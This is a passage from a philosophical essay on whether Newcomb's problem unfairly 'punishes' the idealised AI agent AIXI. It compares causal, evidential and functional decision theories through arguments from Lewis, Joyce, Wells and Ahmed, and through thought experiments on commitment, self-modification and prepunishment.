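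For AIXI, we could let the formula's name refer to a function that returns "one box" after the history in question and otherwise matches AIXI's policy. Such a function exists, so this supposition is much like replacing the agent. We would still have to decide whether Omega's forecast was also about the new function. Kocurek concedes that a vast number of reinterpretations are possible and that the approach is not a complete theory.

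### Whether the two sides disagree

The commenter who called the loss a direct consequence of AIXI's output was using the formula reading, on which a different output would mean a different forecast from Omega, and AIXI would get $1,000,000. The commenter who objected asked how the output could affect an Omega that never evaluated the algorithm. The output can't causally affect that Omega, and on the act reading AIXI would have got $0 if it had taken one box.

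People who think Omega penalises AIXI for what it is can appeal to both the other readings. On the act reading, nothing AIXI did in front of the boxes could have put the million in the opaque box. On the replacement reading, only a different agent could have got the million.

Both claims can be true of the same game. AIXI would have got $0 if only its action had changed, and $1,000,000 if Omega's forecast had changed as well. The two sides disagree only if each insists that its own reading is the only correct one, or the one agents should use when they choose.

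CDT and FDT conflict over how agents should choose. *Confession of a causal decision theorist* calls a decision theory "suppositional" if it values an option by what to expect on the supposition that the agent selects it. CDT holds the forecast fixed under that supposition, while FDT lets the forecast change. We can work out what Omega pays for without settling which theory is better.

The dispute over fairness involves the same ambiguity. Schwarz replies that followers of CDT will deny that Newcomb's problem is fair by Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, because the outcome depends on the player's behaviour and also on the contents of the opaque box, which she does not control.

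With the UTM and history fixed, we can't change AIXI's output without changing the agent, so varying the output can't tell us whether Omega responds to the output or to the type of agent. The replacement test instead changes the agent and keeps the output. An Omega that foresees choices passes that test. With this Omega, the loss does depend on AIXI's output and nothing else about AIXI, though "direct consequence" wrongly suggests that the output caused the loss.

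The claim fails for an Omega that leaves the box empty for anything labelled AIXI. AIXI would get $0 from this Omega even if its formula returned "one box", so it would get $0 on the formula reading too. Replacing it with an AIXI on another UTM wouldn't help either, because the player would need a different label to get the million.

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* offers a way to tell such predictors apart without impossible suppositions. The agent starts with CDT's choice and departs from it only if it can find and check a match between its decision process and some process in the world. If Omega simulates the agent, the agent finds a match and one-boxes. If Omega reads a gene that correlates 99.9% with two-boxing, or responds to which algorithm the agent runs instead of what it decides, there is no such match and the agent two-boxes.

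The agent also weighs its options by the probability *p* that the match is real. If the box would otherwise be empty, one-boxing is worth 1,000,000*p* dollars and two-boxing $1,000, so the agent one-boxes when *p* is above 1/1000. This is the same threshold AIXI applies to action-reading programs.

The post recommends checking a predictor's record with randomised trials, in case the predictor relies on a superficial correlation. For AIXI, we could give Omega many AIXIs with randomly chosen UTMs, some of which make the agent one-box. If Omega fills the box for the one-boxers and leaves it empty for the rest, its forecasts follow what the AIXIs choose. If it leaves the box empty for all of them, it either predicts from the label "AIXI" alone or can't work out what they will do.

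## Whether the loss is a punishment

Suppose that Omega foresees AIXI's choice accurately and responds to nothing else about it, and that AIXI takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000. The payoff is output-based, but someone who thinks that Omega penalises AIXI for what it is can still argue as follows:

1. Omega had already left the opaque box empty when AIXI acted.
2. With the box empty, nothing AIXI could have done would have got it the million.
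3. If nothing an agent could have done would have avoided a loss, the agent doesn't lose because of what it does.
4. AIXI therefore lost the million because of the kind of agent it is.

Nobody disputes that Omega acts first, but one-boxers think this proves little. Suppose an infallible weather forecaster writes "rain" on a card today and seals it in an envelope. The word is already settled, yet it is there because it will rain tomorrow. AIXI's defenders can accept this. They need only claim that AIXI's action can't alter what Omega has already done, and everyone agrees that it can't cause such a change. It is harder to say what AIXI could have done, and followers of CDT have been arguing about that in their own defence since the 1970s.

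### Riches for the irrational

One-boxers usually leave with a million dollars and two-boxers with a thousand, so one-boxers ask, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), replied that two-boxers never had a choice about the million, because when they chose there were "no millions to be had". He thought different conditionals persuade the two sides. One-boxers are persuaded by "If I take one box, I will be a millionaire", and two-boxers by the thought that if they took only one box, they would be a thousand dollars poorer than if they took both.

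Lewis agreed with a moral that Allan Gibbard and William Harper drew in 1978. If someone is very good at predicting behaviour and richly rewards the people he expects to be irrational, irrational people will end up richer than rational ones. Lewis preferred to say that this predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, because the irrational choice comes later and doesn't cause the reward. If Lewis is right, the fact that AIXI gets only $1,000 is not evidence that it reasons badly.

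Lewis then asked whether one-boxers must also accept the moral, and concluded with regret that they don't. He imagined a predictor who changes sides and announces that he will now leave the million only for people he expects to make the choice that is irrational under EDT. Let *d* be the chance of a full box given one-boxing minus the chance given two-boxing. Under EDT, one-boxing is rational when *d* is above 0.001 and two-boxing is rational when it is below.

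| Suppose *d* is | EDT calls irrational | The predictor fills the box for | So *d* is really |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.001 | One-boxing | One-boxers | About 1 |
| Exactly 0.001 | Neither choice | Nobody | 0 |
| Above 0.001 | Two-boxing | Two-boxers | About −1 |

Each row contradicts itself, so this predictor is impossible. Promising the million for a choice would make that choice rational by EDT's standards. A follower of EDT can therefore never be sure, while she is choosing, that the million goes only to people who make the choice she considers irrational, whereas a follower of CDT in Newcomb's problem can be. Lewis called the result a standoff, because two-boxers can consistently say that one-boxers' riches prove nothing and one-boxers can consistently disagree.

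Standard AIXI is in the same position as two-boxers. It can be almost certain that Omega pays other players a million for one-boxing and has left the opaque box empty in its own game, and it will still assign two-boxing the higher value. It therefore expects the low payoff it receives.

Yudkowsky and Soares object to explaining the payoff by saying that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. They accept that explanation when the rewarded rule is already known to be bad, such as choosing alphabetically. But whether one-boxing is irrational is in dispute, so the explanation assumes its conclusion. Saying that Omega penalises AIXI for reasoning ideally has the same weakness, because Hutter proposed AIXI as an ideal and Newcomb's problem is one of the cases that might show it isn't one.

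Getting rich in one problem doesn't establish much about a theory either. Greene (2018) argues in *Success-First Decision Theories* that followers of EDT end up far richer in Newcomb problems, but that this doesn't vindicate EDT because their success doesn't generalise. The parasite stories described earlier, in which evidential agents decline to pet a harmless kitten, are a small example.

### Rachel and Irene

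The best-known defence of two-boxing against the taunt is in a 1999 book by the philosopher James Joyce, which Yudkowsky quotes at length in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*. In Joyce's version, a psychologist has put $1,000,000 in the bank account of anyone he expects to turn down $1,000. Irene turns down the $1,000 and is rich, while Rachel takes it and isn't. Rachel explains that she is not the type the psychologist expects to refuse, and that they both knew this. She argues that it was reasonable to take the $1,000 because it was the most she was going to get whatever she did.

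Irene asks Rachel whether she wishes she were the refusing type. Rachel admits she does, and Irene thinks this settles the matter. Joyce has Rachel answer that people can wish they were refusers and still think they should take the $1,000 whatever type they are. She is "wishing for Irene's options, not sanctioning her choice".

Rachel distinguishes whether a disposition is worth having from whether the act it leads to is rational. Suppose a kidnapper releases only those hostages he is sure will keep a promise to send him money afterwards. A hostage has every reason to want to be someone who keeps such promises, but she may still have no reason to post the cheque once she is home and safe. Rachel thinks that being a refuser is like being a hostage who keeps such promises, and that refusing the money is like posting the cheque.

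Yudkowsky replies that a rational person should never envy someone else's mere choice. Envying a person's genes would make sense if Omega paid for genes. But Omega pays anyone it expects to one-box, for whatever reason, so all Rachel envies about Irene is a choice she could have made herself. His advice is to "just do the act you envy". He compares Rachel to people who jump off cliffs and then complain that those who stayed at the top had an unfair advantage.

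The comparison with cliffs is weaker than it looks, because jumping causes the fall. If Rachel had copied only Irene's refusal, with everything else the same, she would have had nothing. If she had made her own choice but had Irene's bank balance, she would have had $1,001,000, so she lacks the balance. Yudkowsky is right, though, that only a forecast of her choice stood between Rachel and that balance. He and Joyce disagree about whether to hold the forecast fixed when imagining that Rachel chose differently, which is the difference between the act and formula readings set out above.

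Yudkowsky also raises the stakes by supposing that your daughter has a disease that is 90% fatal, the transparent box holds a serum with a 20% chance of curing her, and the opaque box may hold one with a 95% chance. He asks whether you would still insist on the "reasonable" choice. This may persuade someone who two-boxes mainly out of loyalty to a theory, but it doesn't answer the dominance argument, which applies to serums as much as to dollars. Leaving the transparent box behind can't help the daughter if the better serum is already in the opaque box, and it removes her best chance if it isn't.

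Joyce's account of Rachel fits AIXI better than it fits Rachel, because a person might be persuaded by the advice "do the act you envy", while AIXI would treat it as one more observation and go on comparing expected rewards. The advice is more useful to the agent's designer. If the designer chooses a UTM that makes AIXI one-box over one that makes it two-box, and does so before Omega examines the agent, that choice causes the box to be full. Followers of CDT and FDT would therefore both recommend it. They would disagree only about what the agent should do once Omega has left, and Joyce could consistently say that the designer should build an agent that will choose irrationally.

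### Equal opportunity

Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019), turns Rachel's defence into a general test for when wealth is evidence of good decisions. He starts with Bluecomb, a game with the usual boxes but no predictor. A reliable observer puts the million in the opaque box if the player has blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes one box every month and gets $1,000,000. Green, who has green eyes, takes both and gets $1,000. Blue is richer but chooses badly, since he leaves $1,000 behind each time, and Green could not have done better.

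Wells argues that Newcomb's problem is similar. Suppose the predictor scans players' brains and fills the box for those with some neural property that one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack. One-boxers are then richer because they tend to have the property, which usually gives them the chance to win a million. Schwarz's *Why ain'cha rich?* similarly gives the two-boxers' standard response that one-boxers do tend to do better, but not because they choose better.

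Bluecomb fails the replacement test. A blue-eyed player who takes both boxes gets $1,001,000 and a green-eyed one gets $1,000, so the payoff is type-based. The brain scan fails in the same way if a two-boxer can have the property. Wells's comparison therefore works best for a predictor that relies on a sign, like Mr. Psi with his theists. If Omega instead works out the choice directly, it looks only for whether the player is going to one-box, and no two-boxer has that property. Wells could answer that this makes no difference to fairness, because a two-boxer standing in front of the boxes has no more control over the forecast than Green has over his eyes.

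That answer brings back the standoff. We can learn about two choices from the players' winnings only if the players' circumstances differ only in their choices and whatever those choices make a difference to. Followers of CDT take "make a difference" to mean "cause", so they count the contents of the box among the circumstances and reject the comparison as unfair. Followers of EDT think a choice makes a difference to whatever it is evidence for, so they accept the comparison. The comparison can't settle which theory is right, because using it requires first deciding what a choice makes a difference to, and the theories disagree about that.

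Wells looked for a game in which every player has the same chances but the two theories still prescribe different choices. In his Newcomb Coin Toss, a fair coin decides whether a box holds a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The player can take the box free or pay $3,000 for it. A predictor then forecasts whether the player will pay. He turns a light on if the box holds the cheque and he expects the player to take it free, and leaves it off if the box holds the bill and he expects the player to pay. Otherwise, he tosses a coin to set the light. The player may look at the light before deciding, or spend $2,000 to avoid seeing it.

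If the predictor is perfect, a follower of EDT who has looked makes these calculations:

| Light | Pay $3,000 for the box | Take it free |
|---|---|---|
| On | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

She would pay for the box in either case, because paying is good news about what is inside. But before looking, she knows that paying would lose her $2,000 on average, while taking the box free would gain her $1,000. She therefore spends $2,000 to stay ignorant, takes the box free, and loses an average of $1,000 a game. A follower of CDT looks at the light but ignores it, takes the box free, and gains an average of $1,000. Wells suggests that followers of CDT can now ask the follower of EDT, "why ya poor?" The coin gave both agents the same chances, so he concludes that she is poorer because she decides badly.

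Standard AIXI should do as well here as the follower of CDT. With the contents fixed, taking the box free is always worth $3,000 more than paying for it. AIXI would pay only if it gave at least about 30% of its weight to programs in which paying produces the cheque and taking the box free produces the bill. So if Wells is right, AIXI loses no money through its way of choosing when the opportunities are equal, and it ends up poorer in Newcomb's problem because of the opportunities it is given.

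*Equal opportunities in newcomb's problem and elsewhere* disputes this in defence of EDT. It argues that Wells hasn't described a decision problem in which his conclusion holds. His example could be any of four different problems, it claims, and followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT in all of them. It also claims that in another case followers of CDT have the same opportunities as followers of EDT but end up poorer. If this last claim is correct, unequal opportunities don't explain every case in which followers of CDT do worse, and we can't assume that they explain AIXI's losses.

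### Whether AIXI could have had the million

Defenders of CDT say that two-boxers had no opportunity to get a million. Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, calls this the opportunity defence and tries to show that many philosophers aren't entitled to it. He uses a kind of example that Harry Frankfurt introduced in a debate about free will.

A neurosurgeon called Black has hidden a chip in Jones's brain. A certain pattern of brain activity appears whenever Jones is about to decide to vote for McCain. If the chip detects that pattern, Black makes Jones vote for Obama. The pattern never appears, and Jones votes for Obama of his own accord. Many philosophers say that Jones had no opportunity to vote for McCain, although Black never interfered.

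Ahmed changes the example step by step until pressing button O in the voting booth pays $1,000 and pressing button M pays nothing. If the chip detects the pattern that precedes a decision to press M, Black arranges for Jones to get an extra $1,000,000 whichever button he presses. This is a Newcomb problem, with M as one-boxing and O as two-boxing. Jones presses O and gets $1,000.

Black has made sure that Jones will never press M without getting the million, just as he earlier made sure that Jones would never vote for McCain. If Jones had no opportunity to vote for McCain, then he has no opportunity to press M and not get the million. But nobody is stopping him from pressing M. He therefore has an opportunity to press M and get the million, so he can't excuse getting only $1,000 by saying he never had the chance to get more.

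Followers of CDT can escape by saying that an opportunity depends on what would have happened if the action alone had changed. The pattern was absent, so Black would have paid nothing extra if Jones had pressed M, and Jones had no opportunity to get the million. But by the same standard Jones did have an opportunity to vote for McCain, because Black wasn't going to intervene. Ahmed accepts this and concludes only that philosophers can't both deny that Jones had an opportunity to vote for McCain and use the opportunity defence.

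A similar dispute concerns which outcomes are "available". In the philosophical dialogue *Newcomb University*, a character called Causey seems to bring electric shocks on herself by following CDT. One defence of her is that every outcome typically available to someone like her involves a shock, so choosing an ordinary shock over a worse one is no embarrassment. Her critics can reply that a better outcome was available in some other sense.

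If only AIXI's action changes, it is true that nothing AIXI could have done would have got it the million. In Ahmed's other sense of opportunity, the claim is true only if one-boxing wasn't open to AIXI at all. Ahmed cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that an agent has a real opportunity when its own deliberation decides the outcome, and loses one only through outside interference. On this view AIXI had the opportunity to one-box, because one-boxing is on its list of actions, AIXI calculates its value, and nothing outside AIXI prevents it. This holds even though AIXI's formula, UTM and history determine its action, so the calculation could only come out one way.

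### A loss that no act could avoid

AIXI's defenders also need the claim that a loss can't be due to what an agent does if nothing the agent could have done would have prevented it. An everyday example counts against this. A host knows that one of her guests finishes any bottle within reach, so she puts the good wine away before he arrives. He finishes the cheap bottle. Nothing he could have done at the table would have brought out the good wine, but he missed out on it because of how much he was going to drink.

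A defender could say that the guest missed out on the wine because of the kind of drinker he is. As with the car insurer described earlier, that would be right only if the host also hid the wine from a former heavy drinker who she knew would not drink.

Ahmed questions the claim by suggesting that a two-boxer might be responsible for his poverty even if he couldn't have avoided it, though he calls this only a sketch of an argument. He compares the two-boxer to Jones in a version of the voting case closer to Frankfurt's original example. Black waits until Jones has decided how to vote and overrules him if he has chosen McCain. Jones therefore can't avoid voting for Obama, yet he is responsible for the vote if he casts it wholeheartedly.

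Ahmed adds an example from William MacAskill in which the transparent box holds a stick of gum. If the predictor expected the player to take only the opaque box, that box holds a wish that will save a million terminally ill children. Ahmed thinks it reasonable to blame anyone who takes both, for betting other people's lives that he could outwit the predictor. The player will say that by the time he chose, he couldn't have saved the children. We may blame him partly because taking the gum makes him look callous as well as mistaken. If the transparent box held a cure for one child instead, a player who took both could say that he had saved the only child he could, and far fewer people would be sure that he had done wrong.

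The conclusion that AIXI lost because of the kind of agent it is can also be read in two ways. The kind could be agents that will take both boxes in this game, which includes AIXI, a lookup table that two-boxes, a person who two-boxes out of habit and every other two-boxer. The conclusion is then true, but it isn't a complaint, because belonging to that kind just means that the agent will take both boxes. For it to be a complaint, the kind must be one that an agent could belong to and still one-box, such as agents that weigh environment programs by length. An Omega that foresees choices doesn't respond to that kind, because it fills the box for an AIXI whose UTM makes it one-box.

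### What AIXI can't think and can't change

In the 2014 debate on LessWrong, the commenter who blamed the loss on AIXI's output admitted that Omega could be described as "punishing" AIXI for being AIXI. But he said this was the same complaint a CDT agent makes when she thinks Omega is punishing her for being rational. The arguments above support him, since they apply equally to AIXI and Rachel. However, AIXI has two limitations that Rachel doesn't, which might give it a better excuse for losing.

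First, AIXI can't represent the possibility that its action and Omega's forecast both come from its own formula. The same commenter said the trouble is that AIXI doesn't identify with the formula, either in the robot or in Omega's reasoning. *The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue between a critic and a defender of AIXI, explains the wider consequence. A person who sees others take a drug can infer how it will affect her because she thinks she is like them. AIXI can predict those people very well, but it never concludes that it is one of them. Even if AIXI met a physically identical twin, neither could directly infer anything about its own computations from the other's.

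Rachel can understand all this about herself and the psychologist, and she takes the $1,000 anyway. Reflective AIXI, which can represent a predictor that computes its choice, should two-box as well. So the ability to represent such a predictor isn't what separates agents that get the million from agents that don't, but it does affect how we judge them. Rachel has considered the connection between her choice and the prediction and decided that it gives her no reason to refuse the money, whereas AIXI could not consider it.

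Second, AIXI can't rewrite its own program. Yudkowsky says that even causal decision theorists agree that someone who can bind herself to one-box before Omega examines her should do so, because she then causes Omega to fill the box. A causal decision theorist who could edit her own code would make herself a one-boxer if she expected to meet Omega. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with two offers, one that binds her to take one box and takes effect before the forecast, and one that binds her not to smoke in the smoking lesion problem. She would accept the first because it improves her chances of getting the million, and reject the second because it doesn't improve her chances of survival.

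AIXI would not edit itself, because its formula assumes that AIXI will choose all its later actions in the same way. This can lose it a good trade, as in a game set in a simulated grid world where a robot carries cargo worth $1 and Omega carries cargo worth $100. Omega is willing to trade, but it doesn't trust the robot and lacks the resources to simulate it. Omega looks only at the first eight slots of the robot's memory, and drops its cargo only if it finds a short program there that is bound to drop the robot's cargo in return. A simple robot with a fixed script can win. AIXItl, the computable version of AIXI, never wins when it runs on the robot in the ordinary way, however long it trains, because it controls what goes into the output slot but not the slots that hold its own program.

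One critic of this example proposed having AIXItl control the robot indirectly, by outputting a complete new program for it. The robot would run that program and then restore AIXItl from a backup. AIXItl could then satisfy Omega without knowing that the memory it was rewriting was its own. This answers the objection that no machine running AIXItl can alter its code, but the engineer who builds the backup has to foresee the need for it.

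AIXI cannot edit itself, but if it hears about Newcomb's problem early enough, it can commit itself to taking one box by signing a contract like the one described earlier, with a $2,000 fine for taking both. Signing is an ordinary action that comes before Omega fills the box, so environment programs can easily represent Omega as filling the box for players who have signed. Once AIXI has seen enough signatories find the box full, it should sign.

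If Omega has already made its forecast when AIXI first hears of the game, as in the version at the start of this section, neither kind of commitment can cause the box to be full. Rachel can't commit herself in time either. AIXI's inability to rewrite its program puts it at a disadvantage to Rachel only when they have advance warning and no contract to sign.

Neither limitation changes what Omega pays for. If a pupil fails a test because nobody taught him long division, his teacher may well excuse him. But if she marks only the answers, he lost his marks for wrong answers, and a classmate who can divide but makes the same mistakes gets the same mark. Similarly, an incapacity that costs an agent money only through its choices is a reason not to blame the agent, but it doesn't make the payoff type-based.

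The case is different when the incapacity lowers the agent's payoff whatever it chooses. In another game from 2014, a robot and Omega get 2 points each if both cooperate. The robot can get 3 by exploiting Omega, but only after a long calculation that heats its processor. Omega therefore defects whenever the robot heats up, which leaves them with 1 point each. AIXItl runs through a vast number of programs before every action, so it heats up even when it is going to cooperate. A lookup table that cooperates stays cool and gets 2 points, while AIXItl gets 1 point for the same choice because its computation produces heat. AIXI's defenders would have a good case that its loss is a punishment if Newcomb's Omega also measured heat.

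### What "punish" means

In ordinary use and in most legal philosophy, punishing someone means deliberately imposing something unpleasant on them because of an offence they have committed or seem to have committed. Omega's treatment of AIXI fits this definition poorly in several ways.

AIXI leaves the game $1,000 richer than it arrived, and failing to win a larger prize isn't normally a punishment. But whether it seems like one depends partly on how the game is presented. Suppose Omega gave every player a million dollars the day before and took it back from those it expected to take both boxes. The final payoffs would be the same, but losing the million would feel much more like a fine. So AIXI's $1,000 gain is a reason to avoid the word "punish" for the usual version of the game, but it does little to explain why AIXI ends up with less.

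The usual story also omits Omega's motive. Omega might disapprove of two-boxing, or it might be testing its ability to predict. An agent can lose money through a predictor's response to its choices without anyone meaning to punish it. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer with damaging information about herself and her victim. She can start a program that will publish it, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of them, unless the victim sends her $1,000. She predicts perfectly, and starts the program only if she expects the victim to pay.

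Agents that follow CDT or EDT get the letter and pay $1,000 to avoid losing $1,000,000. An FDT agent never gets a letter, because it would refuse to pay. AIXI presumably pays too. It has already seen the letter when it decides, so none of its environment programs can make the letter's arrival depend on its answer. The blackmailer targets AIXI because it would pay, but she does this for profit, not to punish it.

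A harder problem is that a punishment normally follows the offence, whereas Omega acts first. Philosophers have debated whether this order is essential, using cases of what they call prepunishment. Suppose the police know for certain that a driver will speed tomorrow, and that they won't be able to reach him afterwards. Some philosophers argue that the police may fine him today, because the timing doesn't matter if he is certain to speed and the fine fits the offence. Others reply that he is still innocent today, and that fining him now treats him as though he could no longer change his mind.

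The point about changing one's mind has less force for AIXI than for the driver, who might think again overnight. Given its UTM and history, AIXI's formula has one value, and further reflection won't alter it. But the point about innocence applies to both. If nobody deserves a penalty before doing the deed, then Omega can't justly penalise AIXI in advance, even if its predictions about AIXI are always right.

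Prepunishment is also a poor deterrent. Once the driver has paid his fine and knows that he won't get another or have this one refunded, the fine gives him no reason to drive slowly. Standard AIXI is in the same position when it works out that the opaque box is empty, because leaving the $1,000 behind won't put the million in the box. A penalty that comes before the choice can influence only those who take it into account before the forecast, for example by signing a contract, and those who reason as an FDT agent does. By analogy with Lewis's word "pre-reward", one could say that Omega "pre-penalises" two-boxing without suggesting that the choice causes the penalty.

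Even then, a punishment has to be for something the agent does. Omega allows both options, so taking two boxes breaks no rule, and at most Omega attaches a price to it. Yudkowsky and Soares say that Newcomb's problem punishes two-boxers, but they mean only that two-boxers get less because of what Omega expects them to do. They also say that the smoking lesion problem appears to punish agents who try to affect something they can't, which is an equally loose use of the word because a lesion has no aims and can't punish anyone.

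If Omega left the box empty for anything labelled AIXI, whatever it was going to choose, Omega would be treating AIXI unfairly but not punishing it in the strict sense, because punishment is for a deed. Similarly, a shopkeeper who refuses to serve red-haired customers is discriminating against them, and they have a much better grievance than someone he banned for shoplifting. The phrase "punished for being AIXI" confuses these two grievances. If Omega withholds the million because of what AIXI will do, it isn't withholding it because the agent is AIXI.
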